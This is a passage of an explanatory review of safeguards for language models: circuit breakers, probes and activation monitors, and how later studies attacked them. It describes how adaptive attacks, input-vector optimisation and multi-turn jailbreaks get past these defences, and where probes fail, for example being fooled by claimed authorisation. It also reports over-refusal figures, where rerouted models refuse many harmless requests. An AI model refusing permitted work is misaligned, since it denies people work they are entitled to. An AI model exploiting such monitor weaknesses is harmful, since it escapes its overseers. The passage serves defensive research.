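Each test ended with a single harmful call. Agents in use today may take hundreds of steps, and a harmful task can consist of steps that look innocent individually, so this experiment provides little evidence about them. It also covered only misuse by a user. Zou and colleagues suggest that suitable training examples might let circuit breakers stop an agent from lying or seeking power, but they did not test this.

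### Protection depended on the training examples

Rerouting that works against many attacks may still fail on harms missing from its training examples. To test this, the researchers split their harmful training text into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six categories, averaging the results over six attacks. In the table, "same" is the attack success rate on the category the model was trained on, and "others" is the mean rate on the other five.

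| Trained only on | Llama, same | Llama, others | Mistral, same | Mistral, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.6% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| Illegal activities | 8.2% | 18.1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% |
| Cybercrime | 4.4% | 48.6% | 3.8% | 19.4% |
| Chemical and biological | 1.6% | 50.8% | 0.4% | 25.0% |

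Every model resisted requests from the category it was trained on. Training on broad categories protected against other harms much better than training on narrow ones. The worst case was a Llama model trained only on cybercrime, which complied with 80.1% of misinformation requests.

On five of these six attacks, the average success rate against the original Llama is 42.8% across all kinds of harm. A Llama trained only on cybercrime or on chemical and biological weapons therefore seems to have gained no protection against other harms. For the original Mistral, the average on the same five attacks was 77.9%, so even its narrowest training carried over substantially to other harms. The paper doesn't explain why the two models differ.

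Training on other categories of harm protected least against requests about chemical and biological weapons. For Llama, attacks in this category succeeded 20.6% to 51.2% of the time when the training text came from another category. Developers are especially concerned about these weapons and would have to include examples of them in the training text. This limits the claim that a circuit breaker is "attack-agnostic", since the developer still has to anticipate the harm.

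### Could a probe do the same job?

If rerouting works because the model represents harmful content distinctly, a probe should be able to detect that content and stop the answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which first described the method, did not compare it with probes. The published version of the paper adds this comparison, which directly tests reading activations against controlling them because both safeguards were trained on the same harmful and harmless text.

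The researchers trained linear probes and multilayer perceptron (MLP) probes on the activations at each token of the responses. The MLPs were small neural networks with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Both kinds took their input from layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama. If a probe flagged even one token, the researchers replaced the answer with a refusal.

To keep the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted each probe's threshold until its over-refusal rate on the WildChat requests was about the same as the rerouted model's. For Llama, both probes and the rerouted model came out at 6.2%. For Mistral, the probes were at 3.6% and the rerouted model at 3.4%. The comparison then covered five of the ten conditions. These are the success rates on Llama:

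| | Original | Linear probe | MLP probe | Rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Written by people | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Transferred prompts | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Character strings | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Input vectors | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| **Average** | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The linear probe stopped nearly three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks without changing the model. Rerouting stopped about nine-tenths and did better in every row of the table. The gap was smaller on Mistral, where the average attack success rate was 14.3% with the MLP probe and 11.2% with rerouting. The MLP probe did better than rerouting on prompts written by people (5.2% against 6.8%) and on input vectors (13.0% against 15.7%). The linear probe's rates on Mistral average 17.2%, although the paper prints 19.0%.

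Rerouting outperformed the probes even though the probes faced an easier test. Rerouting is part of the model's weights, so an attacker who optimises an input against a rerouted model is also working against the safeguard. The attacks on the probed model aimed only to make it comply, and the attacker did not know about the probe. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this was a weaker test and that attackers can often defeat probes easily. An attacker who knew about the probe could search for inputs that produce both a harmful answer and a low probe score, which would probably raise the attack success rates.

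But these probes were simple. Each read a single layer and was trained without the smoothing and weighted loss that Cunningham and colleagues later used to improve theirs. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network had already narrowed the gap in 2024. The experiment is good evidence that rerouting beat a basic probe on this data, but much weaker evidence that controlling a model's representations is generally better than reading them.

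Both safeguards had a false positive rate of 6.2% in this comparison, and their ranking may not hold at another rate. That rate is very permissive for a monitor, compared with the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on WildChat. An operator can change a probe's threshold in seconds, but rerouting has no threshold to adjust after training, so moving it to a much lower rate would mean retraining the model.

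A developer can use both methods. Zou and colleagues propose adding a probe to a rerouted model as another layer of defence, but they did not measure how much this would help.

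## Did the circuit-breaker results hold up in later tests?

The results partly held up. Other groups attacked the models released by Zou and colleagues and mostly found success rates similar to those first reported for familiar single-turn attacks. Protection was much weaker in multi-turn conversations and on most of the reasoning models tested. The rerouted Llama also refused many more harmless requests than in the first measurements.

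### Why a fixed set of attacks can mislead

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks measures how well it stops those attacks, but real attackers try something else when an attempt fails. A defence may score well only because it disrupts the search a known attack uses, while a slightly different search would succeed. Adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, are therefore a better test, although failing to find one that works doesn't prove that none exists.

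New defences for image classifiers repeatedly looked strong until somebody tried harder to break them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected a similar problem in how circuit breakers had been tested against an attack that optimises input vectors directly. In other fields, an attacker who can set a model's inputs to any values should always succeed, yet Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of only 9.6% and 15.7% for the two rerouted models. Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% success against both models with this type of attack.

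The attacker in this setting has a copy of the model and can feed it vectors that correspond to no real text. A customer of a hosted model sends text through an API, the interface that connects outside software to the model, and would have to find words with the same effect, so the result may not carry over. Schwinn and Geisler call the setting unrealistically strong for proprietary models but recommend it as a sanity check. They also reached 100% against three models without circuit breakers, so their result shows that the original test overstated the defence, not that rerouting makes a model easier to attack.

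The choice of judge can change the result almost as much as the choice of attack. Simko and colleagues attacked the rerouted Llama's input vectors with six settings and kept the most harmful answer for each request. The attacks succeeded on 90% of requests according to HarmBench's classifier, but on only 29% according to StrongREJECT, a classifier that grades harmfulness on a finer scale. HarmBench's classifier tends to judge an answer by its opening even when the rest is nonsense, as it often is with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler also used HarmBench's classifier, but found only one false positive when they checked a sample of 20 answers by hand.

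Changing the attack's settings could reverse the ranking of two defences, so a test with only one configuration could have made either look better. With one configuration, the attack's success rate, as scored by StrongREJECT, was 2% against circuit breakers and 20% against their successor, RepBend. With another, the rates were 12% and 2%.

### What other groups reproduced

Yousefpour and colleagues tested both public rerouted models as baselines for RepBend. Prefilling succeeded 3.3% of the time on Llama and 5.4% on Mistral, and automatically generated character strings succeeded 3.4% and 9.4% of the time. All four figures are within two percentage points of the original 2024 results. However, plain HarmBench requests succeeded 13.4% of the time on both models, compared with 1.2% on Llama and 4.9% on Mistral in 2024. The reason is unclear, but the two groups may have used different sets of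 requests.

Later tests also supported the claim that rerouting preserves ability. Simko and colleagues found that the rerouted Llama and the original model both scored 75.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rerouted model scored less than 0.2 points lower.

A stronger version of the character-string attack, whose goal adapts to the model under attack, raised the success rate on the rerouted Llama from 2.9% to 13.8% as scored by HarmBench's classifier, and from 1.4% to 3.8% as scored by StrongREJECT. Rerouting still gave substantial protection, since the same attack succeeded 52.5% or 40% of the time on the original Llama, depending on the scorer. Many of the answers that HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful broke down into stuttering partway through.

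Over-refusal was a bigger problem than the first tests had shown. Yousefpour and colleagues tested for it with two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. On XSTest, Llama with circuit breakers answered 85.8% of the requests, about as many as Llama without them. On harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, it answered 52.4%, compared with 92.0% without circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had included XSTest examples in their retain set, which probably explains why the model didn't refuse many more requests on that test.

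Better training data can fix much of this. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained the circuit breaker on their own mixture, the Llama version answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and its average attack success rate barely changed (8.6%, versus 8.0% for the public model). However, that mixture included other WildJailbreak prompts, so the test was easier than one with unfamiliar requests. On Mistral, retraining also restored compliance, but attack success rose from 11.7% to 19.2%.

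### Does the harmful representation depend on the attack?

Zou and colleagues assumed that a harmful answer produces similar activations however the attacker obtained it. Simko and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by changing the capitalisation of harmful requests and answers or translating them into five languages. They then measured how far each defence had moved the activations on the altered text, compared with the original text:

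$$\frac{d(h'_{\text{altered}},\, h_{\text{altered}})}{d(h'_{\text{original}},\, h_{\text{original}})}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after the defensive training, and $d$ is the distance between them. A ratio of 1 means the defence acts equally strongly on both texts. The score is the average of the lowest ratios for each of 159 requests. Using cosine distance, circuit breakers scored 0.49. The defence carried over to new formats, but on the least favourable one it moved the activations only about half as far. The ratio measures only this movement, and a smaller movement may still be enough to stop an answer.

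Jailbreaks vary more than changes of format do. In *JailbreakScope*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of jailbreak on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last ten or so layers, they still classified some kinds as harmless but classified others as harmful. The activations for some successful attacks stayed close to those for the harmful examples throughout, so a jailbreak can work without making the request look harmless to the model.

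These measurements weaken the assumption that all attacks look alike inside the model, but they don't refute the case for circuit breakers. He and colleagues took most of them at the last token of the prompt, whereas rerouting also acts on the answer, and they did not test any rerouted models. Their probes may also track refusal more than harm. When they translated two of the three probe directions into words, one end of each corresponded to words such as "Sure" and the other to "Sorry" and "cannot". Chua and colleagues found that a jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal signal while leaving its harmfulness signal intact.

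### Conversations of several turns

The clearest evidence that the protection depends on the type of attack comes from conversations that begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards a harmful one. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the public rerouted Llama this way in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They ran 20 automated attacks of up to ten turns for each of ten harmful goals. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, ten percentage points less often than on the original Llama. The effect of rerouting varied widely by goal. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another. These rates are approximate because the model that judged the answers didn't always agree with the researchers.

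To find out why, the researchers trained two probes on Zou and colleagues' single-turn examples, one for the original model and one for the rerouted model. Both probes classified over 99% of held-out tokens correctly. The researchers then applied them to the final harmful answer in each of five successful attacks, which they had carried out and checked by hand. They kept the wording of the answer the same and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model was given.

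The probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the earlier conversation was included. Adding just one earlier turn usually caused the sharpest drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again. The same words can therefore produce different activations depending on what came before. Presenting the whole history as a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the content of the conversation rather than its division into turns.

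Five conversations are a small sample, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might be detecting some other difference between short and long exchanges. But the attack results show that protection learned from single exchanges transferred poorly to conversations. Zou and colleagues had claimed protection only against single-turn attacks.

Adding conversations to the training data closes most of the gap, but it increases over-refusal. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, trace the problem to borderline requests, such as a question about how a drug harms the body. Their activations lie close to harmful ones, and rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary adds 500 borderline requests with helpful answers to the retain set and introduces a third loss:

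$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\cos(r',\, b)\big)$$

Here $r'$ is the new activation on a refusal of a harmful request, and $b$ is the original activation on a borderline request with a helpful answer. The loss pushes $r'$ and $b$ towards a right angle. It uses refusals because, according to the paper, the other losses move most harmful activations towards those of refusals.

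Lu and colleagues added these changes one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks and the average over-refusal rate on four sets of harmless requests:

| Training | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| Circuit breaker, single-turn examples | 34.8% | 12.4% |
| With multi-turn examples added | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| With borderline examples added | 12.8% | 19.4% |
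| With the separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 13.7% | 11.9% |

Most of X-Boundary's protection in conversations came from the multi-turn training examples, and the other two changes removed most of the extra refusals. This is good evidence that rerouting can work in conversations if its training covers them. But the multi-turn examples came from the research that produced one of the three attacks, and the borderline requests came from the same source as one of the four over-refusal tests. These overlaps could make X-Boundary look better than it would on unfamiliar traffic.

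### Changing the loss

Other successors address weaknesses in the rerouting loss or train against attacks on the activations themselves. Latent adversarial training belongs to the second group, and researchers developed it separately from circuit breakers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version. For each harmful prompt, the training procedure first looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ more likely:

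$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(h+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

The function $g$ is the rest of the model, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}(g(h+\delta^{*}),\, y)$, which makes a refusal $y$ likely despite that change. The researchers applied changes at four layers and only at the prompt's tokens. Unlike rerouting, which is meant to break the harmful answer, this method is meant to produce an ordinary, readable refusal.

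On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with refusal training and similar training on the input vectors. Prefilling attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time, down from 48.8% for the original model and 13.5% with refusal training alone. Attacks using character strings succeeded 0.9% of the time, down from 19.7%. MMLU fell by 2.5 points. The combination took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, but far less than R2D2. They did not compare it with circuit breakers, and they used a different judge, so we can't tell from the published figures which works better.

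RepBend keeps the basic design of rerouting but uses four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h'_s - h_s \rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert h'_u - h_u \rVert_2 - \beta\, C(h'_u) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term keeps activations on safe text ($h_s$) close to their original values, and the second pushes activations on unsafe text ($h_u$) away from theirs. $C$ is the average cosine similarity among the new unsafe activations, so the third term draws them together. The last term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on safe text close to the original ones. In Yousefpour and colleagues' own tests, eight kinds of attack succeeded 3.1% of the time on average against RepBend's Llama, compared with 8.0% for the public circuit breaker. Attacks on the input vectors of RepBend's Llama succeeded 3.3% of the time.

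Simko and colleagues then tested the same RepBend model against their triplet loss, which separates harmful activations from harmless ones as well as from their old positions. The table gives StrongREJECT's attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, followed by accuracy on GSM8K:

| | Adaptive character strings | Input vectors, best of six | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 90.2% | 75.4% |
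| Circuit breaker | 3.8% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| RepBend | 6.3% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| Triplet loss with attack network | 2.5% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

RepBend did worse than the circuit breaker it had outperformed in its own paper. Attacks on its input vectors succeeded on 73% of requests, according to HarmBench's classifier, which Yousefpour and colleagues had also used. RepBend also lost a third of its accuracy in mathematics, although its developers had measured an average decline of only about one point across eight ability tests that included GSM8K. The triplet models look best in this comparison, but their own developers ran it. Attacks on the models' input vectors still succeeded on 66% and 76% of requests, according to the same classifier.

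### Reasoning models and larger models

Circuit breakers have worked inconsistently on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Lu and colleagues applied circuit breakers to a version of Llama-8B that had learned to reason from the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell only from 55.4% to 52.8%, and two multi-turn attacks worked nearly as well as before. X-Boundary reduced compliance with plain requests to 13.3%, and it cut the success rate of one multi-turn attack from 83.5% to 34% and the other from 58.5% to 27%.

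*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) tested circuit breakers on four reasoning models. The circuit breakers improved safety on only one, an 8-billion-parameter R1 model, and lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by nearly 10% on two of the others. The paper's own method, SafeReAct, also trains low-rank adapters, but to restore safety behaviour that later training has hidden. It brought harmful answers close to 0% on two standard collections of harmful requests. Because those collections are fixed, the result doesn't show how SafeReAct would do against an attacker who adapts.

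The two studies' results for the 8-billion-parameter model seem to conflict, which suggests that training details matter. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their activations differently. Or the standard settings may train these models too little, as Chua and colleagues found for an ordinary Qwen model. Neither study rules out rerouting for reasoning models, but developers can't assume that the published recipe will work on them.

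The largest model in these tests, Qwen2.5-14B, has 14 billion parameters. A circuit breaker trained with multi-turn examples cut the average success rate of multi-turn attacks on it from 57% to 12%, and X-Boundary cut it to 14%. The average over-refusal rate was 48% with the circuit breaker and 8% with X-Boundary. The 48% figure needs checking, because the X-Boundary paper lists the same rates for the circuit breaker and ordinary refusal training on two of the four over-refusal tests. RepBend reduced the same model's compliance with plain harmful requests from 17.2% to 7.5%.

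Yousefpour and colleagues list the leading commercial models, which are much larger, as untested. Computing demands may become an obstacle for the more elaborate methods. Training the 8-billion-parameter triplet model with its attack network took up to 12 hours on one H200 processor, and Simko and colleagues doubt that the method would scale easily to hundreds of billions of parameters. None of these follow-up studies repeated the 2024 experiments with images, agents or halting probes, so the original paper is still the only evidence for those results.

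## Do these monitors detect harm or only dangerous-sounding topics?

Suppose a company finds malicious software on its network. An employee asks a model to explain what the program did so that the company can repair the damage. Someone else asks the model to adapt the same program to attack another company. The two requests share most of their technical vocabulary, so a monitor that reacts to the topic will flag both, even though only the second is harmful.

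Simple probes trained on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests respond partly to the harm itself and partly to the subject and wording. They usually score a harmful request higher than a similar legitimate one, but in recent tests they also flagged many of the legitimate requests. Better training data reduces this problem considerably but can't eliminate it, because sometimes the harm depends on who is asking.

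### Good ranking without a usable threshold

Add a second pair, about fraud. One user wants to train bank staff to recognise a scam, and another wants a script for carrying it out. Suppose a probe gives the four requests these invented scores:

| Subject | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Fraud | 5 | 3 |

The probe scores the harmful request higher in both pairs, but no single threshold classifies all four requests correctly. A threshold of 4 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the legitimate one about malware. A threshold of 8 allows both legitimate requests but misses the fraud script, and a threshold of 6 makes both mistakes. In this example, a harmful purpose adds 2 points to the score, while changing the topic from fraud to malware adds 4.

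100% of the pairs are in the right order, but AUROC is only 0.75. This is because AUROC also compares requests across subjects, and the fraud script (5) scores below the legitimate malware request (7).

### Seventy matched pairs

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on matched pairs like these. Its main set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs in ten categories. A language model drafted the requests, and Schwarz checked by hand that each pair shared a topic and a similar form but asked for different actions. The labels depend on the action requested, so a request to analyse or translate dangerous material counts as harmless.

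For each of five open models, Schwarz computed a difference-of-means direction from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests scored above it, then applied the direction and threshold unchanged to Twin-70 and to an easier test that combined the remaining AdvBench requests with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest.

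| Model | AUROC, easier test | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
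| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

The Llama threshold caught every harmful request but also blocked all but one harmless request. The same five thresholds blocked at most 3 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, so an operator who had tested only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms. Three other sets, totalling 380 pairs, gave similar results.

Other developers had altered the Llama model and the smaller Qwen to suppress refusals, but this can't be the main explanation for the poor results, because the unaltered Mistral 7B did almost as badly. Length may also have contributed, though Schwarz did not isolate its effect. The probes use the highest value that each number in the activation reaches in the request, and a longer request has more chances to produce a high one. Twin-70 requests are 20 to 38 words long, while a typical XSTest prompt is one short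 question.

Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the error rates for missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones still averaged 23% to 33%. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, made the opposite mistake. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

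A monitor that reads the answer has more evidence, because the answer shows what the model is providing. For three of the models, Schwarz also scored up to the first 20 tokens of the answer by comparing their activations with stored harmful and harmless examples. AUROC on Twin-70 was 0.88 to 0.95, but the fixed threshold still flagged 46% to 74% of the harmless requests and 63% to 70% of XSTest's safe prompts. A monitor that reads the whole answer might do better.

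### Are probes just keyword detectors?

In an earlier study, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the collections used in training, but caught only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the datasets used in training. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to distinguish the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, so a probe could do well in training without learning anything else. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words, because two classifiers can produce the same results using different features.

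A more direct test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the requests correctly. The probes had evidently learned the writing style of the harmful collections. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

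The models themselves did much better when asked directly whether requests were harmful. They were right at least 96.5% of the time, although this was on the ordinary requests, not the rewritten ones. Schwarz found a smaller gap between model and probe. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the more harmful of two matched requests 98% of the time, while its probe ranked 87% of the same pairs correctly. The model can evidently make distinctions that a simple probe does not extract.

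Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn shallow patterns, but their evidence supports this only for probes trained on a few hundred requests, with harmful and harmless examples taken from different collections. Results also vary with the details of the probe. Schwarz's probes flagged at most about 1% of the same safe XSTest prompts.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

One remedy is to train monitors on harmful and harmless requests that share alarming words. XSTest provides such requests, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones written as contrasts. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person.

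In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest for four base models (models without chat training) and tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. For comparison, Tsatsos also trained several text-only classifiers on the same prompts. The best of these classifiers used sequences of three to five characters.

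Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The test used 1,319 harmful-sounding prompts that the benchmark's moderation process classified as safe, and 655 prompts that it classified as toxic.

| | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Safe but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
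| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

The XSTest results are good evidence that probes can detect more than keywords. On OR-Bench, most of that advantage disappeared for Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which partly reproduces Wang and colleagues' negative result. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. They could tell sensitive requests from everyday ones, but were much worse at telling which sensitive requests were harmful. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels.

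Thresholds transferred badly here too. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the base model further. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two later versions of its model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.03. The false alarm rate was less stable, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the safe but alarming OR-Bench prompts. A developer who reuses a probe on a new model therefore needs to check the threshold again, even if the probe still ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones as well as before.

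### What better training data can fix

If a probe was never trained to separate legitimate from harmful requests on the same subject, the obvious remedy is to train it on such requests. Google's hard negatives for its Gemini probes serve this purpose. Schwarz tested the remedy on three of the models by training probes on some of the Twin-70 matched pairs. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on the remaining pairs, with an average error of 4% to 11%, and an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets.

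The activations therefore contain enough information to separate most of these pairs. However, text-only classifiers trained on the same pairs reached 0.908 to 0.955, so the wording alone is still enough to separate many of them. Language models drafted the requests, so a probe may partly be learning how those models phrase harmful and legitimate requests, which real users might phrase differently.

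Broader training data also helped, even without matched pairs. Schwarz collected about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted two probes to them for each model. Both probes refine the difference of means by accounting for how activations vary within each group. On Twin-70, AUROC rose to between 0.943 and 0.974. With thresholds set on the broader data, the probes caught 87% to 97% of harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of harmless ones.

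This is a large improvement on blocking 69 out of 70, but it would still be a serious nuisance for people who work on these subjects. On the other three sets, the probes blocked only 5% to 14% of harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of harmful ones. Schwarz had also changed the prompt format, the way of combining tokens and the fitting method, so the wider data may explain only part of the improvement. Schwarz had also picked these two methods because they already ranked the pairs well, so they could do worse on new requests.

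### Rules over smaller concepts

Another approach is to stop treating harm as a single concept. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a detector for 23 smaller concepts, which they call cognitive elements, and combine these with logical rules. Some elements are topics, such as taxation, and others are things the model does, such as making a threat. Five of the nine rules are:

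| Misuse | Elements that must appear |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | A threat AND taxation |
| Racist content | Creating content AND ethnic identity AND (a threat OR hate speech) |
| Phishing | Creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking for something OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (an attack on a database) | Writing a database query AND incorrect query syntax |
| Election propaganda | Creating content AND electoral politics |

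A question about a tax return involves taxation but no threat, so it should not trigger the first rule.

To train the detector, the researchers collect a few hundred short examples of each element. They tell the model to think about the element while revising each example and record its activations as it writes. A small recurrent network then learns to estimate, at every token, the probability that each element is present. During a conversation, the monitor keeps a list of the elements that have appeared so far and checks it against the rules. An operator can write a new rule from existing elements without retraining, and a reviewer can look up which elements and tokens caused an alert.

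The main test used Mistral-7B. For each kind of misuse, the researchers generated harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, such as the history of an ethnic group. GAVEL flagged at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged, was 96%. A classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse had a balanced accuracy of 92%, and it flagged 7% of harmless conversations on average and 35% of those related to phishing. The comparison supports using finer concepts, although the two detectors also had different training examples.

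GPT-4.1 wrote the training examples and the test conversations, so the test may have been easier than real traffic. On existing collections of harmless conversations, GAVEL's false positive rate was 0.8% for DialogueSum but 8.8% for UltraChat, which would be too high for a general chatbot. In the main test, GAVEL caught 94% of the harmful conversations with 1% false positives. GPT-4, reading the text with the same definitions, also caught 94% but had 6% false positives. Without the definitions, it caught 92% with almost no false positives. When the researchers buried the harmful content in harmless chatter, GAVEL still caught 86% to 100% of the conversations in each category, while GPT-4 caught at most 55%. GAVEL adds only about 0.2 milliseconds per token.

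Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that writes elements and rules automatically from a description of the misuse. On samples from three existing collections, its rules caught 76% to 98% of harmful examples. The researchers report only recall for this test, not how often the rules flagged harmless examples.

A rule can also be too broad even if the detector identifies every element correctly. The election rule would cover a neutral article about a candidate, and the phishing rule would cover an honest newsletter that asks readers to click a link. The database rule would cover a deliberately faulty query written for a security lesson. A more detailed rule could exclude some of these cases, but only if the conversation contains the information that shows they are legitimate.

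### When harm depends on who is asking

Schwarz writes the correct label for a request as

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

where $T$ is the text, $I$ is the user's intent and $C$ is the context, including the user's role and authorisation. More varied data can teach a probe to read $T$ better, for instance by separating the requested action from the subject and the style. It cannot supply parts of $I$ and $C$ that are missing from the conversation.

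Suppose 100 people ask a model, in exactly the same words, to look for weaknesses in a server. Ninety own the server and ten plan to break into it. The model computes the same activations for all 100 requests, so a probe gives them all the same score. The monitor therefore either blocks everyone, including the 90 legitimate users, or lets the ten intruders through. A text classifier has the same limitation. At best, developers could learn from training data that nine in ten such requests are legitimate, which would help them set the threshold but not identify the intruders.

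Both authorised users and intruders can claim to have permission, so a probe that learned to lower its score after such a claim would be easy to fool. Twin-70 doesn't test for this, because its labels account for authorisation only when the request mentions it, and are based on the assumption that what the request states is true.

The operator has to get this information elsewhere, such as from a verified identity or proof that the user owns the server. Schwarz suggested combining such evidence with limits on use, human review and the option of leaving unclear cases undecided, but did not test a complete system. An operator could also set a higher threshold for a verified security team than for anonymous users.

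Authorisation matters much less for content that a public chatbot should not give anyone, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. The text itself usually contains enough information to determine whether it is harmful, and better training data and thresholds can reduce most of a monitor's errors.

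## How do activation monitors compare with input and output classifiers?

Probes need far less computation than text classifiers. In two 2026 studies, the best probes detected cyber misuse about as well as general-purpose language models that read the text, though results varied by test. Google's probe missed more disguised attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, while Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe found more of the harmful steps in long sessions than three language models did. Anthropic also uses a third option, in which the model that held a conversation assesses it afterwards.

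### What each monitor can see and do

Text classifiers come in two main forms. A prompted classifier is a general language model with the policy written into its instructions, and a fine-tuned classifier has had extra training on labelled examples. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes using both forms, built from Claude models, with several running at once and each covering a specific type of harm. The table compares text classifiers with activation monitors:

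| | Activation monitor | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The monitored model's activations on the prompt and the answer so far | The prompt, the answer or both, as text |
| When it can act | At any token, while the model reads or writes | Before the model starts, at intervals during the answer, or before the user receives it |
| Extra computation | Very little, since the activations already exist | A second model has to read the text |
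| Access needed | The model's internals while it runs | Only the text |
| If the model changes | The threshold needs checking, and the probe may need retraining | The same classifier still works, though its threshold may need checking |
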